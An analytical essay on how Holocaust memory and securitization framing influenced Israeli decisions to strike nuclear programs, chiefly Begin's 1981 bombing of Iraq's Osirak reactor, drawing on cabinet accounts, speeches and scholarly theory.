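# Holocaust memory and existential-threat framing in Israeli decisions to strike nuclear programs

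## Background: preventive strikes, existential threats and Holocaust memory

Israel attacked nuclear facilities in Iraq in 1981, Syria in 2007 and Iran in 2025. A second war with Iran followed in 2026. Prime ministers from Menachem Begin to Benjamin Netanyahu have defended such attacks, or threats of them, as a way to prevent a second Holocaust. The Holocaust, in which Nazi Germany and its collaborators murdered six million Jews, ended three years before Israel's founding. According to a figure quoted in *The Holocaust, Securitization of Iran and Israel's Iran Policy* (Ağdemir, 2016), about one in three Israelis in the early 1950s was a survivor.

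A leader who believes that a hostile neighbour means to repeat the Holocaust has a reason to strike first, but a leader who wants to strike for some other reason, such as keeping a rival from matching Israel's own nuclear arsenal, also has a reason to talk about the Holocaust. Both would give the same speeches, so speeches alone cannot show whether saying that a people faces annihilation changes what its leaders do or only how they explain it. Comparing decisions helps more, especially where public statements did not match actions. Israel bombed the Syrian reactor without publicly acknowledging it at the time, and for years threatened an attack on Iran that it did not make.

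### Preventive and pre-emptive force

A pre-emptive strike is meant to forestall an attack that the striking state believes is about to happen. The usual example is the Israeli air attack of 5 June 1967, which destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground after Egypt had massed its army in Sinai. A preventive strike is meant to stop a danger that may arise later, before the adversary is able to attack. The Israeli raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981 was preventive, since Begin himself estimated that Iraq was still years away from a bomb.

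The two call for different evidence. A government that claims to be pre-empting can point to troop movements or intercepted orders, and others can check some of this afterwards. A government that strikes preventively relies on a chain of forecasts: that the adversary will get the weapon, that nothing short of force will stop it, and that it would then use the weapon even though retaliation would be devastating. The last of these is a forecast that deterrence will fail, deterrence being the prevention of an attack by making the attacker expect unacceptable retaliation. (Lawyers deal with part of the difference under the heading of imminence, the requirement that an attack be close at hand before a state may use force in anticipation of it.)

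After the Osirak raid, Israel made prevention a standing policy, which commentators call the Begin doctrine. As Ağdemir quotes it, Israel will never let an enemy country that aspires to destroy it "develop, manufacture or purchase weapons of mass destruction". The doctrine applies to any enemy that has this aim and seeks such weapons, regardless of timing or how likely the enemy is to use them.

### How an issue becomes a matter of survival

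Securitization is political scientists' term for persuading an audience that an issue threatens survival and so justifies extraordinary measures. Ole Wæver developed the idea in Copenhagen in the late 1980s, and Barry Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde built it into a theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Drawing on the philosophy of language, they argued that calling something a security issue is an act performed by speaking. An introduction for students published by E-International Relations repeats their examples of other such acts, which are betting, giving a promise and naming a ship.

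Securitization requires a speaker, a threatened object, an audience and an extraordinary measure. The speaker, someone with standing such as a prime minister or an intelligence chief, declares that something will perish unless somebody acts at once. The thing under threat, which the theorists call the referent object, may be a state, a people or the natural environment. The declaration is only a "securitizing move" until an audience accepts it. That audience may be a cabinet for an air raid, the voters for a long war, or perhaps a foreign ally for the supply of aircraft and bombs. Acceptance opens the way to the extraordinary measure, which the audience would ordinarily refuse or at least want to debate. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) quotes the theorists' phrase for this, politics taken "beyond the established rules of the game".

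A securitizing move fails if the audience rejects it, but it is less clear what counts as success. A 2003 definition by Buzan and Wæver, quoted in Stritzel (2007), requires that a political community share the belief in an existential threat and that this "enable a call for urgent and exceptional measures", whether or not anyone carries them out. Rita Floyd reads the Copenhagen School as setting a stricter criterion, under which the actor must break normally binding rules and take emergency measures. In *Security and the Environment*, Floyd proposes dropping audience acceptance from the definition, so that a securitization exists once the relevant agent changes its behaviour and justifies the change by citing the declared threat.

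These differences matter when the measure is an air strike. Suppose a prime minister convinces most of the public that a foreign reactor threatens the nation's survival, but the generals then talk the cabinet out of bombing it. The prime minister has succeeded by the 2003 definition but failed if success requires a strike. Or suppose a handful of ministers order the raid and tell the public nothing. They have clearly taken an extraordinary measure, but any persuasion happened in private. For decisions to strike, the most useful standard probably requires both that the people able to stop the strike accept that survival is at stake and that the leaders then order it for that reason. The attempt fails if those people refuse, or if they agree and nothing changes.

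In their theory of securitization, Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde declined to "peek behind" a declaration of threat and decide whether the threat was real, so finding a successful securitization does not show whether the alarm was justified. They also had no way to establish a speaker's motives. Floyd objects that an analyst who asks why someone securitized an issue can do little more than repeat the speaker's stated reasons. She proposes looking at who benefits. She infers that the speaker meant to protect the people said to be in danger if the policy matches the rhetoric, and otherwise that the speaker wanted something else, such as funding or a reason to exist. This is a sensible first check, but it will not identify a politician who believes in the danger and also expects to win votes by fighting it.

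Copenhagen School scholars mostly opposed securitization, which they thought was bad for democracy and likely to cause conflict. But they accepted that it is sometimes unavoidable, giving the example of a state faced with an "implacable or barbarian aggressor". Israeli leaders who invoke the Holocaust are claiming that exception.

### What an analogy does for a decision

An audience can accept that survival is at stake and still disagree about what to do. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied how leaders move from seeing a danger to choosing a response, focusing on the American decisions to escalate in Vietnam in 1965. Lyndon Johnson and his advisers kept comparing Vietnam with earlier crises, including Munich in 1938, Korea in 1950 and the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954. Khong found that policymakers use such comparisons to define their situation,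 judge the stakes and suggest a response. They also use them to assess each option's chance of success, dangers and morality.

The 1938 comparison is the claim that a present adversary is in the position Hitler was in at Munich, when Britain and France let him take part of Czechoslovakia, and that concessions now will lead to catastrophe later. Anyone who accepts it already regards the adversary as insatiable and the stakes as enormous. On this view, negotiation only gives the enemy time, early force does less harm than the war that would otherwise come, and compromise is both shameful and foolish. A cabinet that accepts the comparison has therefore answered most of the questions it might debate before examining what this particular adversary wants or has.

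"Holocaust analogy" is the wider term and covers any comparison of a present adversary, weapon or delay with Nazi Germany, the death camps or the failure to stop them. A speaker who recalls Auschwitz may be talking about the stakes, or about how foolish it is to rely on other countries for rescue, and may have no view on whether bombing a reactor will work.

Sceptics reply that politicians choose their analogies after they have made up their minds. Khong answered by examining which option Johnson chose. Johnson could have escalated in several ways, some much harsher than others. An official with Korea in mind would want to fight, but would also remember that China entered that war when American troops pushed too far north, and so would prefer gradual pressure to an all-out assault. Johnson chose gradual pressure. A mere pretext for war would have justified the harsher options just as well.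 Khong also concluded that officials tend to use analogies badly, picking them for surface likeness and clinging to them when colleagues point out the differences.

A better test for the Israeli cases than counting references to Hitler is whether the analogy favoured one of the available options over the others and whether the leaders chose that option. Ağdemir, who applies securitization theory to Israel's policy on Iran, thinks the Holocaust has clearly influenced Israeli leaders. However, much of his evidence consists of their speeches and memoirs, which a sceptic would discount.

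### The Holocaust in Israeli security debate before 1981

Israelis did not always make this comparison readily. In the 1950s many were embarrassed by the Jews of Europe, whom they saw as having gone passively to their deaths. An essayist in The New York Review of Books recalled a school textbook, widely used until at least the end of that decade, that described a famous poem about the 1903 Kishinev pogrom as a portrayal of the "disgraceful shame and cowardice" of Diaspora Jews.

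The trial of Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer who had organised the deportations to the death camps, did much to change this. Agents of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, seized him in Argentina in 1960 under the direction of their chief, Isser Harel. A court in Jerusalem tried him the next year, and survivors gave evidence in public. In her doctoral thesis, *Trauma and the Making of Israel's Security*, Starman argues that the trial helped the survivors but "traumatised" the rest of Israeli Jewish society, who came to identify with them. In her account, this produced a national narrative in which almost any danger could look like annihilation. It is doubtful that a whole country can suffer trauma in the clinical sense. It is much easier to accept that the trial gave Israelis, including those who had been nowhere near Europe, a common story about the Holocaust.

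The historian Idith Zertal has written a book about how Israeli politicians exploited the Holocaust, chiefly David Ben-Gurion, the country's first prime minister, and the right. In *The gray truth, from Eichmann to Rabin*, Segev judged the book essentially correct but too one-sided in some of its arguments. Yet in the next episode, Ben-Gurion was the one who resisted.

In July 1962, less than two months after Eichmann's execution, Egypt test-fired a series of rockets that Germans had helped to build. According to The Jerusalem Post's *An atmosphere of near panic*, the first of these Germans visited Egypt in April 1960, and by the end of 1961 three leading engineers had moved there and recruited about 35 more scientists and technicians. On 16 August 1962, Harel brought Ben-Gurion a document that his service had photocopied from Egyptian intelligence mail.

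Harel was the most alarmed by the project and ran a covert campaign of intimidation and violence against the scientists. The campaign became public in March 1963, after Swiss authorities arrested two of his agents for threatening the daughter of one of the engineers. Israeli newspapers and radio then warned of atom bombs, deadly microbes, death rays and a cobalt warhead that would scatter radioactive particles. In *Nasser's 'Nazi Rockets'*, Howard describes a country preoccupied with the prospect of another Holocaust because of exaggerated claims. The fear did have some basis, since Israel had received intelligence that Egypt could now fire radioactive material, according to Israel Hayom's *Declassified 1960s documents point to Israeli-German crisis*.

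On 20 March the Knesset, Israel's parliament, unanimously passed a resolution calling for an end to the German scientists' work in Egypt. Members charged that the Germans' aims would "expose to destruction" a state where the survivors of the Nazi holocaust had gathered, the Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported at the time in *Knesset Asks Germany to End Activity of Her Scientists in Egypt*.

Begin then led the right-wing Herut party in opposition. The Nazis had killed his family, and he had written in his memoir, *The Revolt*, that the world "does not pity the victims; it respects the warriors". In his Knesset address on the affair, *Whoever Tries to Destroy Us Will Be Destroyed* (Begin, 1963), he started with what Germans had done to Jews less than a generation earlier and urged members to unite against continued relations with Germany. A year later, in *The German Scientists* (Begin, 1964),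 he still warned that German help to Egypt would destroy Israel if it went unchecked.

Ben-Gurion had been on leave as the controversy grew. When he returned, he told Harel he disagreed with his reading of events, and Harel resigned. Ben-Gurion told the cabinet that he did not accept Harel's "political evaluations", according to JTA's *Chief of Israel's Security Services Resigns; Germany Is the Issue*. JTA's *Israel Will Continue to Seek Recall of German Scientists from Egypt* reports that he also complained to a parliamentary committee that people in the public debate had lost sight of the actual balance of arms in the region.

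Ben-Gurion told a special session of the Knesset on 7 April that grave concern over Egypt's designs "should not throw us off our balance". Israel's security, he said, rested on the deterrent power of its army and on its international standing. Begin retorted that Ben-Gurion had made the security chief a "scapegoat" and was trying to tone down the March resolution. The left-wing party Mapam also attacked the prime minister. The Knesset rejected a full debate by 67 votes to 47, according to JTA's *Knesset Defeats Motion to Debate Resignation of Security Chief*. Ben-Gurion had a diplomatic reason to urge calm, since he was trying to improve relations with West Germany and the affair was wrecking that effort.

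Harel appears to have overestimated the danger from the Egyptian project. His successor, Meir Amit, thought so, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Damocles*, and the project petered out. Accounts differ on why. *Operation Damocles* cites the journalist Ronen Bergman, who attributes this to jobs that the West German government offered the scientists, and adds that they may have accepted out of fear for their lives. A writer in the German weekly Jungle World blames the engineers' rivalries and incompetence, the Mossad's attacks, and Egypt's turn towards the Soviet Union, which had more to offer. If the attacks did contribute, Harel was partly right about what would end the project.

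The affair fits the theory of securitization awkwardly. Speakers declared a threat to survival and parliament accepted it without a dissenting vote, but the violence had already begun in secret, and Ben-Gurion halted it after the public alarm. The people talking about a second Holocaust did not want less discussion, either. Begin demanded a full parliamentary debate, and Ben-Gurion, who was trying to calm the alarm, prevented one. Because the scientists were German, memory of the Holocaust turned Israeli anger on the West German government, and Ben-Gurion was reportedly unhappy about this shift from an anti-Egyptian to an anti-German policy. Eighteen years later, Begin drew on the same memory to justify bombing a reactor.

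By May 1967, four years later, the danger was much closer. Egypt moved its army into Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping, and on 25 May Israeli intelligence picked up signs of a surprise air attack on Israel's air bases and its nuclear reactor at Dimona. According to notes the Wilson Center published with the Israeli minutes, Egyptian fighters crossed into Israeli airspace the next day while the ministerial defence committee was meeting, and two of them flew towards Dimona at more than 50,000 feet. The chief of staff, Yitzhak Rabin, took the prime minister, Levi Eshkol, aside and, according to two historians of the crisis, told him of an intercepted message about coordination between fighters and bombers. Another general, Ezer Weizman, expected at least 40 aircraft over Dimona, possibly that night. Shimon Peres, then in opposition, told a parliamentary committee that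 the situation was even worse than in 1948, the year of Israel's war of independence.

Eshkol still said that Israel could not go to war before it had exhausted diplomacy. In Washington that day, President Johnson told the Israeli foreign minister, Abba Eban, that American intelligence saw no sign of an imminent Egyptian attack. Egypt did not attack, and Israel struck ten days later.

Public statements during the crisis and the war were full of references to the Holocaust. In a passage Ağdemir quotes, Eban told the UN Security Council in June that the state under threat was "the last sanctuary" of a people that had seen six million killed two decades before. Starman takes the contrast between this dread and Israel's quick victory as a sign that Israelis, reliving an older trauma, had exaggerated the threat. That argument relies on hindsight. On 26 May Eshkol had reports of specific aircraft,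 a specific target and an intercepted signal, which were enough to cause fear without any memory of the Holocaust. It is also hard to argue that dread of annihilation hurried him, since he waited. But the memory may have made the worst reading of the evidence easier to believe, for ministers and even more for the public.

### Elkana's plea to forget

The sharpest Israeli attack on this use of memory came from Yehuda Elkana, a philosopher of science whom the Nazis had sent to Auschwitz at the age of ten. He published it as an essay in the newspaper Haaretz on 2 March 1988, about three months into the first Palestinian uprising. He had seen soldiers breaking civilians' arms and wanted to know what caused such conduct.

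In *The Need to Forget*, Elkana saw existential anxiety as a deeper cause than personal frustration. He thought this anxiety fed on a reading of the Holocaust in which the whole world is against the Jews and they are its eternal victims. He wrote that two nations had come out of Auschwitz, a minority who say "this must never happen again" and a frightened majority who say "this must never happen to us again". He called the majority's belief a "tragic and paradoxical victory of Hitler". He argued that a democracy is in danger when the memory of the dead takes an active part in its decisions. He concluded that Israelis must learn to forget, by which he meant that the Holocaust should stop being the central axis of national life, not that schools should stop teaching it.

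Elkana was writing about the Palestinians and did not discuss nuclear programs. He also offered little evidence that memory was the cause. He doubted that the conflict would have gone as it did if the Holocaust had shaped Israeli thinking less deeply, but that conjecture cannot be tested. *Holocaust Memorial Day?*, an op-ed from the Israel Democracy Institute, reports that most of the published responses were furious. It complains that Israelis have since forgotten the lesson the Holocaust holds for all of humanity.

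The Holocaust historian Saul Friedländer gave a more measured response to Elkana's essay in a lecture at the Van Leer Institute in Jerusalem. In *Some Reflections on Transmitting the Memory of the Shoah and its Implications*, Friedländer (2023) argued that a society keeps the memory of a traumatic event for as long as that memory serves a need, and reshapes it as circumstances change. He expected the memory of the Holocaust to stay alive in Israel. If he is right, leaders can decide how to use that memory but not whether the country forgets it. The political scientist Ian Lustick has argued that a Holocaust ethos now rules Israeli public life, but Michman, DellaPergola and colleagues (2017) contest this in *A Reply to Ian Lustick's Article*.

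Elkana's complaint rests on two claims that the record of Israeli decisions can support or undermine. Both concern existential-threat framing, which is presenting a problem as a matter of survival, so that the usual weighing of drawbacks and odds seems inappropriate.

- **The framing narrows debate.** If this is true, then once a leader has invoked annihilation, ministers and officials should consider fewer options, ask less about costs, and pay a higher price for dissent. Open and effective opposition from people who share the same memory would count against it.
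- **The framing lowers the bar for force.** If this is true, leaders should strike on weaker evidence, or at a lower probability of catastrophe, than they would accept for a lesser danger. It would count against the claim if leaders who made no use of the framing struck on evidence just as thin.

Either can be true without the other. A cabinet may debate every option for months and still bomb a reactor on evidence it would reject in any other matter. The public may also stop debating while generals privately persuade the prime minister not to strike.

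## Iraq, 1981: Begin and the Osirak reactor

On 7 June 1981 Israeli F-16s bombed an almost finished research reactor at al-Tuwaitha, outside Baghdad. France had designed and supplied the reactor, which was called Osirak in France and Tammuz in Iraq. Daragahi (2021) reports in *Israel’s 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam’s nuclear ambitions* that at least ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian died. Begin had discussed the reactor with ministers, generals and the American ambassador for almost a year before the strike, so we can examine how he reached the decision as well as the speeches that followed it.

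The evidence about that decision is uneven. The main sources from the time are a cable that the ambassador, Samuel Lewis, sent to Washington two days after the raid, the Israeli government's public statement, and news reports based on leaks. Most accounts of the private discussions are later recollections. Several come from a volume that the Menachem Begin Heritage Center published in 2003, whose contributors included strong supporters of the raid such as the chief of staff, Rafael Eitan, and the foreign minister, Yitzhak Shamir. By then Iraq had fought and lost the 1991 Gulf War without a nuclear weapon, which made the raid easier to defend. The official minutes would be better evidence, but Israel keeps security cabinet transcripts closed for 50 years. Israel State Archives (2017) opened those from the 1967 war on that schedule, so the ones from October 1980 are unlikely to appear before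 2030.

### From diplomacy to a decision

Israel first tried to stop the reactor by other means. Ford (2005), in *Israel's Attack on Osiraq*, lists about a dozen Israeli approaches to French officials between 1975 and January 1981. Among other things, Israel asked France to supply Caramel, a fuel far less enriched than the weapons-grade uranium in the contract. The French replied that Caramel was untested and that Iraq had not ordered it. In April 1979, three days before the reactor's core was due to leave for Iraq, intruders blew it up at a plant near Toulon. The French blamed the Mossad, according to a June 1981 Time cover story, and delivery slipped by two years.

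In July 1980 Begin, recovering from a hospital stay, asked Lewis to his home and spent the whole meeting talking about his fear of an Iraqi bomb. He wanted President Carter to stop further shipments of enriched uranium before it was "too late". Lewis (1981), in *Israeli Strike on Iraqi Nuclear Facility*, recalled warning Washington then that Israel might attack within six months. When Lewis brought a reassuring answer in August, Begin told him that Israel did not intend to rely on promises. On 30 September two Iranian jets bombed the site. They did little damage, but the French and Italian technicians left for months. Lewis became convinced that Israel had been about to attack and had shelved its plan when the Iranians struck first.

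Ministers were already debating a raid. According to Time, the debate followed an intelligence report that Iraq might be able to start making two or three small nuclear weapons within a year. Deputy prime minister Yigael Yadin, interior minister Yosef Burg and education minister Zevulun Hammer opposed an attack because they thought it would damage relations with the United States. Shamir and agriculture minister Ariel Sharon supported Begin. Ford, relying on the Israeli journalist Shlomo Nakdimon, describes two cabinet meetings in October. At the first, on 14 October, Begin favoured military action but wanted more talks with the French and the Americans. Israel's ambassador in Washington then told him that Iraq had 30 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, and at an emergency meeting Begin asked for a decision in principle. The cabinet agreed by a reported vote of 10 to 6.

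The justice minister, Moshe Nissim, recalled that about half of those who spoke opposed the raid. According to Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Opera*, which draws on the 2003 volume, opponents argued that an attack would unite the Arab world, amount to an act of war and harm the new peace with Egypt. They also expected it to lead to an attack on Israel's own reactor at Dimona, an Arab arms build-up, and a European and American embargo. The heads of the Mossad and of Military Intelligence also opposed the raid, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Striking Osirak*, and dissenters doubted it would succeed. Eitan later said that he had let the General Staff officers give their opinions and that they split evenly.

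At one meeting before the raid Begin reportedly said, "A giant clock hangs above our head, and it is ticking." The remark appears in a biography by Daniel Gordis, and a review published by The Washington Institute explains it as a reference to *The Clock Overhead*, a novel by the Holocaust survivor who wrote as Ka-Tzetnik. Despite the urgency of the remark, Begin then waited most of eight months. *Time* counted five planned dates for the attack. He cancelled the November date because the technicians had gone and work on the reactor seemed to have stopped. He dropped a February date after Yadin repeated his objections, and one in March for reasons that never became public. In May the ministerial committee let Begin choose the day himself, and he postponed again after the leader of the opposition, Shimon Peres, protested.

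Yadin eventually changed his mind. Eitan recalled that the decisive news was that France would soon ship 90 kilograms of enriched uranium fuel, because an attack after the fuel was loaded would risk spreading radiation. Ezer Weizman, who had resigned as defence minister in 1980, still thought the plan "adventurist" and leaked it to an opposition politician in May. He also lobbied several ministers to prevent the raid, according to JTA's *Behind the Headlines the Unofficial Information Network* (1981). Begin gave the order on 5 June, after two new reports that Iraq might start the reactor as early as the first week of July.

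### Begin and the Holocaust

Begin grew up in Brisk, now Brest in Belarus. He admired his father, a timber merchant, for acts such as clubbing a Polish officer who was trying to cut off a rabbi's beard. The Nazis killed Begin's parents and most of his family. Begin was in a Soviet prison for Zionist activity until 1941, and moved to Palestine soon after his release.

In 1952 Begin fought Ben-Gurion's plan to accept reparations from West Germany so fiercely that the Knesset suspended him for three months. According to a biography cited by Tovy, a historian of Herut's campaign against relations with Germany, he pictured the prime minister haggling over money with the murderers of his family. Tovy also quotes a study of Begin's attitude to the Holocaust that calls it "a leading factor" in his decisions. Begin had been talking this way for three decades, and it had often hurt him politically,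 so it is hard to believe that he took up the subject in June 1981 as a convenient excuse. But he could have been sincere and still ordered the raid for other reasons.

The most direct evidence that Begin connected the Holocaust with the decision to bomb Osirak comes from Eitan, who recalled him insisting that he would not be the man in whose time there was a second Holocaust. If the quotation is accurate, Begin was thinking about blame as well as danger. A leader who reasons this way will consider it much worse to wrongly do nothing than to bomb a reactor needlessly. But Eitan was recalling a private conversation more than twenty years later, and he had pressed for the raid himself.

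In *When Armageddon loomed*, Yehuda Avner, an aide who was with Begin on the afternoon of the raid, described a more practical worry. He recalled Begin handing him a summary of a Mossad psychological portrait of Saddam Hussein. It described a cruel megalomaniac who would take high risks and was prepared to use a nuclear weapon soon after getting it, even if retaliation might follow. Such a portrait gives a reason to doubt deterrence that is unrelated to the Holocaust. Avner's account also shows how memories change. In it, Begin dictates a closing promise of "whatever preemptive measures are necessary", but those words are not in the published statement.

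### The public case

The Israeli government's statement, reproduced in full in Jewish Virtual Library's *Statement on the Bombing of the Iraqi Nuclear Facility* (1981), never mentions the Holocaust. It begins by saying that the reactor was meant to produce atomic bombs, according to "sources whose reliability is beyond any doubt". The target would be Israel, as Saddam had supposedly announced. According to the statement, the bombs would be as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and Iraq could make them from enriched uranium or plutonium.

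The Israeli government said it had learned of two possible dates for starting the reactor, the beginning of July and the beginning of September. After that the reactor would be "hot", and bombing it would spread lethal fallout over Baghdad and hurt tens of thousands of residents. The government argued that no Israeli government could contemplate that, so Israel would have had to watch passively while Iraq built bombs that its "ruling tyrant" would not hesitate to use. It said it had therefore acted "to ensure our people's existence". It also said that no foreign experts had been hurt because the air force had attacked on a Sunday, but in fact a French technician had died. Commentators turned a promise near the end of the statement into the Begin doctrine.

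The weakest part of the government's argument is its claim that Saddam would not hesitate to use nuclear weapons against Israel. The government was predicting that deterrence would fail, but it offered no support beyond calling him a tyrant. Begin would have found it awkward to say more. The CIA had concluded in 1974 that Israel had nuclear weapons, but Israel did not acknowledge them, so he could hardly explain in public why they would fail to deter Iraq.

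At his press conference on 9 June, Begin invoked the Holocaust to justify the strike. Time's *Attack* quotes him describing a "terrible dilemma" between acting now and staying passive, which would mean losing "the last opportunity" to destroy the reactor without mass casualties in Baghdad. If Israel had waited, he said, the country and the people would have been lost, and Jews would have suffered "another Holocaust". He added, "Never again, never again." By then he had raised the number of Iraqis he said a later raid would have hurt from tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands.

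Begin also said that the Nazis had killed 2.5 million Jewish children and that hundreds of thousands of children in Israel would have met a similar fate, according to JTA's *Israel Raid Becomes Tangled in Election Campaign Politics*. He said that France and Italy, which had helped Iraq, "should have remembered the Jewish tragedy". At a campaign rally later that week, he gave the number of children killed as 1.5 million. He had read that the American defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, wanted to cut off military aid to Israel, and he asked whether Weinberger had not heard of the children "thrown into the gas chambers". Weinberger had not urged a cutoff, according to Time. Begin was now using the murdered children to question an ally's right to criticise, which had little to do with how dangerous the reactor was.

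Begin drew on the Holocaust differently when he mentioned Zyklon B, the gas the Nazis used in the death camps, to explain why Israel could not bomb a working reactor. Radioactivity, he said, "is also a poison". In this comparison, the potential victims were the people of Baghdad, and Israeli pilots would have released the poison. The memory of the Holocaust thus ruled out a late strike, which made an early one more attractive.

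Following Khong's work on Vietnam, one can ask whether an analogy favours one option over the others. The Zyklon B remark is the best sign in Begin's speeches that the Holocaust analogy did, provided he reasoned that way before the raid and not only after it. But a cabinet that never thought of Zyklon B might also have refused to irradiate a city, out of decency or fear of how other governments would react.

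### Could the practical argument stand alone?

The hot-reactor argument gives a cabinet that already wants to destroy the reactor a reason to do so before the fuel goes in, but it does not explain why the reactor has to be destroyed. Lewis recognized this at once, telling Washington that Begin's claim of a very narrow window had credibility "once you accept his premise", which was that an Iraqi weapons capability would become an unacceptable risk to Israel within one, two or three years.

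Begin could have defended that premise without mentioning Nazi Germany. Iraq had fought Israel in 1948 and never signed an armistice, Israel was small enough for a few bombs to ruin it, and the Mossad thought Saddam might accept retaliation. The government's own statement made its whole case this way. This practical argument still depended on existential-threat framing, because if an Iraqi bomb would merely have weakened Israel's position, the cabinet could have let the July date pass and waited to see what François Mitterrand, the newly elected French president, would do.

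The argument also greatly affected the standard of proof by moving the last moment for action from the completion of a bomb to the start-up of a reactor. This was perhaps years earlier, when there was bound to be less evidence of what Iraq intended. Anyone who accepted the argument had to treat waiting for better evidence as giving up the option to strike.

Begin's "last opportunity" was only the last chance to bomb this reactor from the air without fallout. After that, France would still have controlled the fuel supply and kept technicians at the site. A French official told American diplomats in July 1980 that France would irradiate the uranium before shipping it, which would make it unusable in weapons. Daragahi found this in documents that the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, released in 2021. The Iraqis did not know about the precaution, so France could not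 publicize it to reassure anyone else. Irradiating the fuel would not, however, have stopped Iraq from using the reactor to make plutonium.

### How the government handled evidence

Begin relied on a quotation to prove that Iraq meant to use a bomb on Israel. He said that after the Iranian attack, Iraq had announced that Iranians need not fear the reactor because it was "not intended to be used against Iran, but against the Zionist enemy". The Israeli government's statement attributed the idea to Saddam, but at the press conference Begin read the words out as coming from a Baghdad newspaper.

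About a week after the raid, an Israeli newspaper reported that the Foreign Ministry had told its missions abroad to stop quoting Saddam to this effect. According to JTA, officials had realised they had no direct quotation from any Iraqi leader and no proof that Saddam had said it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Begin bloopers cause credibility gap* reports that official sources confirmed they could not document the quotation and offered other hostile passages from the Iraqi media instead. Twenty-four years later, Ford nonetheless printed the words as a statement by Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz.

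Israel had better quotations than the doubtful one. A Lebanese newspaper had reported that Saddam described the program in 1975 as the first Arab attempt at nuclear arming, and a member of Iraq's ruling council said in 1977 that the Arabs must get a bomb. These statements suggest that Iraq wanted a nuclear weapon, but they do not show that it would attack Israel with one, as the doubtful quotation had seemed to do.

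Begin was also mistaken about a secret underground plant at Osirak. At a garden party on 10 June, he told guests, including journalists, that the raid had destroyed a hidden chamber 40 metres below the reactor, where Iraq was going to make its bombs. The next day he corrected the depth to four metres but still said that the room was for secret work. The reactor's French designers and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspected Iraq's nuclear sites, denied that the room existed. Israeli military experts told the newspaper Maariv that they had no information about one, and American officials found no evidence of it. Time suggested that Begin probably meant a sealed area where physicists conduct experiments with neutrons. Yet on 14 June, *Recap of Israel's Attack on Iraq's Nuclear Reactor, June 7, 1981* (Kroeger, 1981) still described a heavily fortified facility that Begin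 had "disclosed".

Estimates of how soon Iraq could have a bomb varied enormously:

| Source | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Israeli intelligence report, autumn 1980 | Iraq might start making two or three small weapons within a year |
| Begin in private, as Lewis understood him | An unacceptable risk within one to three years |
| Begin at the press conference | Three to five bombs of 20 kilotons "in the near future" |
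| American estimates in June 1981 | Two to ten years |
| Sigvard Eklund, head of the IAEA | Ten years, even if Iraq tried |

Eklund and American officials also disagreed about whether Iraq meant the reactor for weapons. Eklund accepted Iraq's denial, while the Americans believed that Iraq at least wanted the option. In December 1980, Lewis had told Begin that the United States had no "hard evidence" that Iraq intended to build weapons, but that the program was larger and moving faster than Iraq's apparent needs required. He also noted that Israeli and American experts basically agreed about how far Iraq had got and differed only slightly about when it could explode a device.

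That agreement matters more than Begin's errors. The quotation and the underground plant entered the public argument only after the raid, and no record shows that either persuaded a minister in October. They do suggest how Begin treated doubt once he had committed himself. When Washington asked for specific intelligence about weapons work at the reactor, Israel replied with vague worst cases, according to a White House document that Daragahi cites. In December 1981 Begin called the raid "an act of salvation" in a message to Lewis and said of the Iraqi bomb, "We had no doubt about that," as printed in JTA's *Text of Begin’s Statement* (1981).

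### Dissent in the cabinet, secrecy outside it

Existential-threat framing did not close down discussion among ministers in October 1980. Six of them reportedly voted no, the intelligence chiefs disagreed with the prime minister, and Yadin's objections helped to delay the operation months after he had lost the vote. Some opponents had their own ties to Nazi persecution. Burg was born in Dresden and left Germany only in 1939, and Peres's grandfather died in the Holocaust. It is not clear that the opponents doubted an Iraqi bomb would endanger Israel, since most of their recorded arguments were about the harm an attack would cause.

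Few people were involved in the decision, however. Begin was his own defence minister after Weizman left, and Ford thinks this reduced the dissent the cabinet heard. On the afternoon of the raid, Begin's military secretary invited the ministers to Begin's house one by one, each believing that he alone was coming. When Begin told them planes were on their way to Iraq, one muttered, "You mean Syria." They had voted for a raid in principle, but most had no say in whether it should happen that day.

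The public had no say and learned of the attack almost 24 hours after it happened. Begin had told Peres, the opposition leader, about the plan in December 1980, and Labor's leaders heard more from friends in the civil service and the cabinet. On 10 May 1981 Peres wrote privately to Begin, asking him to desist. In the text that Avner quotes, Peres called the reported deadlines unrealistic and warned that the raid might bring about what it was supposed to prevent. His letter was among the few serious challenges to the raid from outside the government.

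After the raid, Begin released Peres's letter. He had just told the country that he had saved it from destruction, and now he was showing that his rival would have stopped him. Peres replied that he had objected only to the date, which was the day of the French presidential election. The letter ends by objecting to action "at the present time", but the rest reads like opposition to the raid itself. A few days later the cabinet secretary, Arye Naor, accused Labor of spreading "false propaganda" that encouraged other countries to condemn Israel. The UN Security Council did so on 19 June, in Resolution 487.

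Labor's spokesman on the raid, the former chief of staff Mordechai Gur, attacked Begin's "hysterical use of the threat of a holocaust" and noted that Begin had warned a month earlier of a holocaust of Christians in Lebanon. Gur also said he had information that the reactor was further from completion than Begin claimed. A newspaper close to Labor published a cartoon of the prime minister as a loud-mouthed "Supermouse". But Gur insisted that Israel had acted within its right to self-defence. Labor questioned the timing, the intelligence and Begin's tone, but never said that Israel should have left the reactor alone, though Peres had come close to saying so in May.

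Some of this caution probably came from the charge that critics would have allowed a second Holocaust. Gur gave another explanation, telling reporters that he had to "walk on hot coals" because both friends and enemies were attacking Israel over the raid. Oppositions often hesitate to criticise a successful military operation while foreigners are condemning it, whether or not the prime minister has invoked the past.

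### Psychology or strategy

Psychological studies of preventive war, such as Jonathan Renshon's *Why Leaders Choose War* (2006), focus on the leader who makes the decision, which makes Begin an obvious subject. *Radical Responses to Radical Regimes* (1995), a paper from an American defence institute, quotes a blunt psychological explanation of the strike, in which "Hussein was Hitler" to Begin and the reactor was a technologically advanced Final Solution. On this view, Begin had no doubt that Iraq would use a nuclear bomb, so he did not weigh that danger against others.

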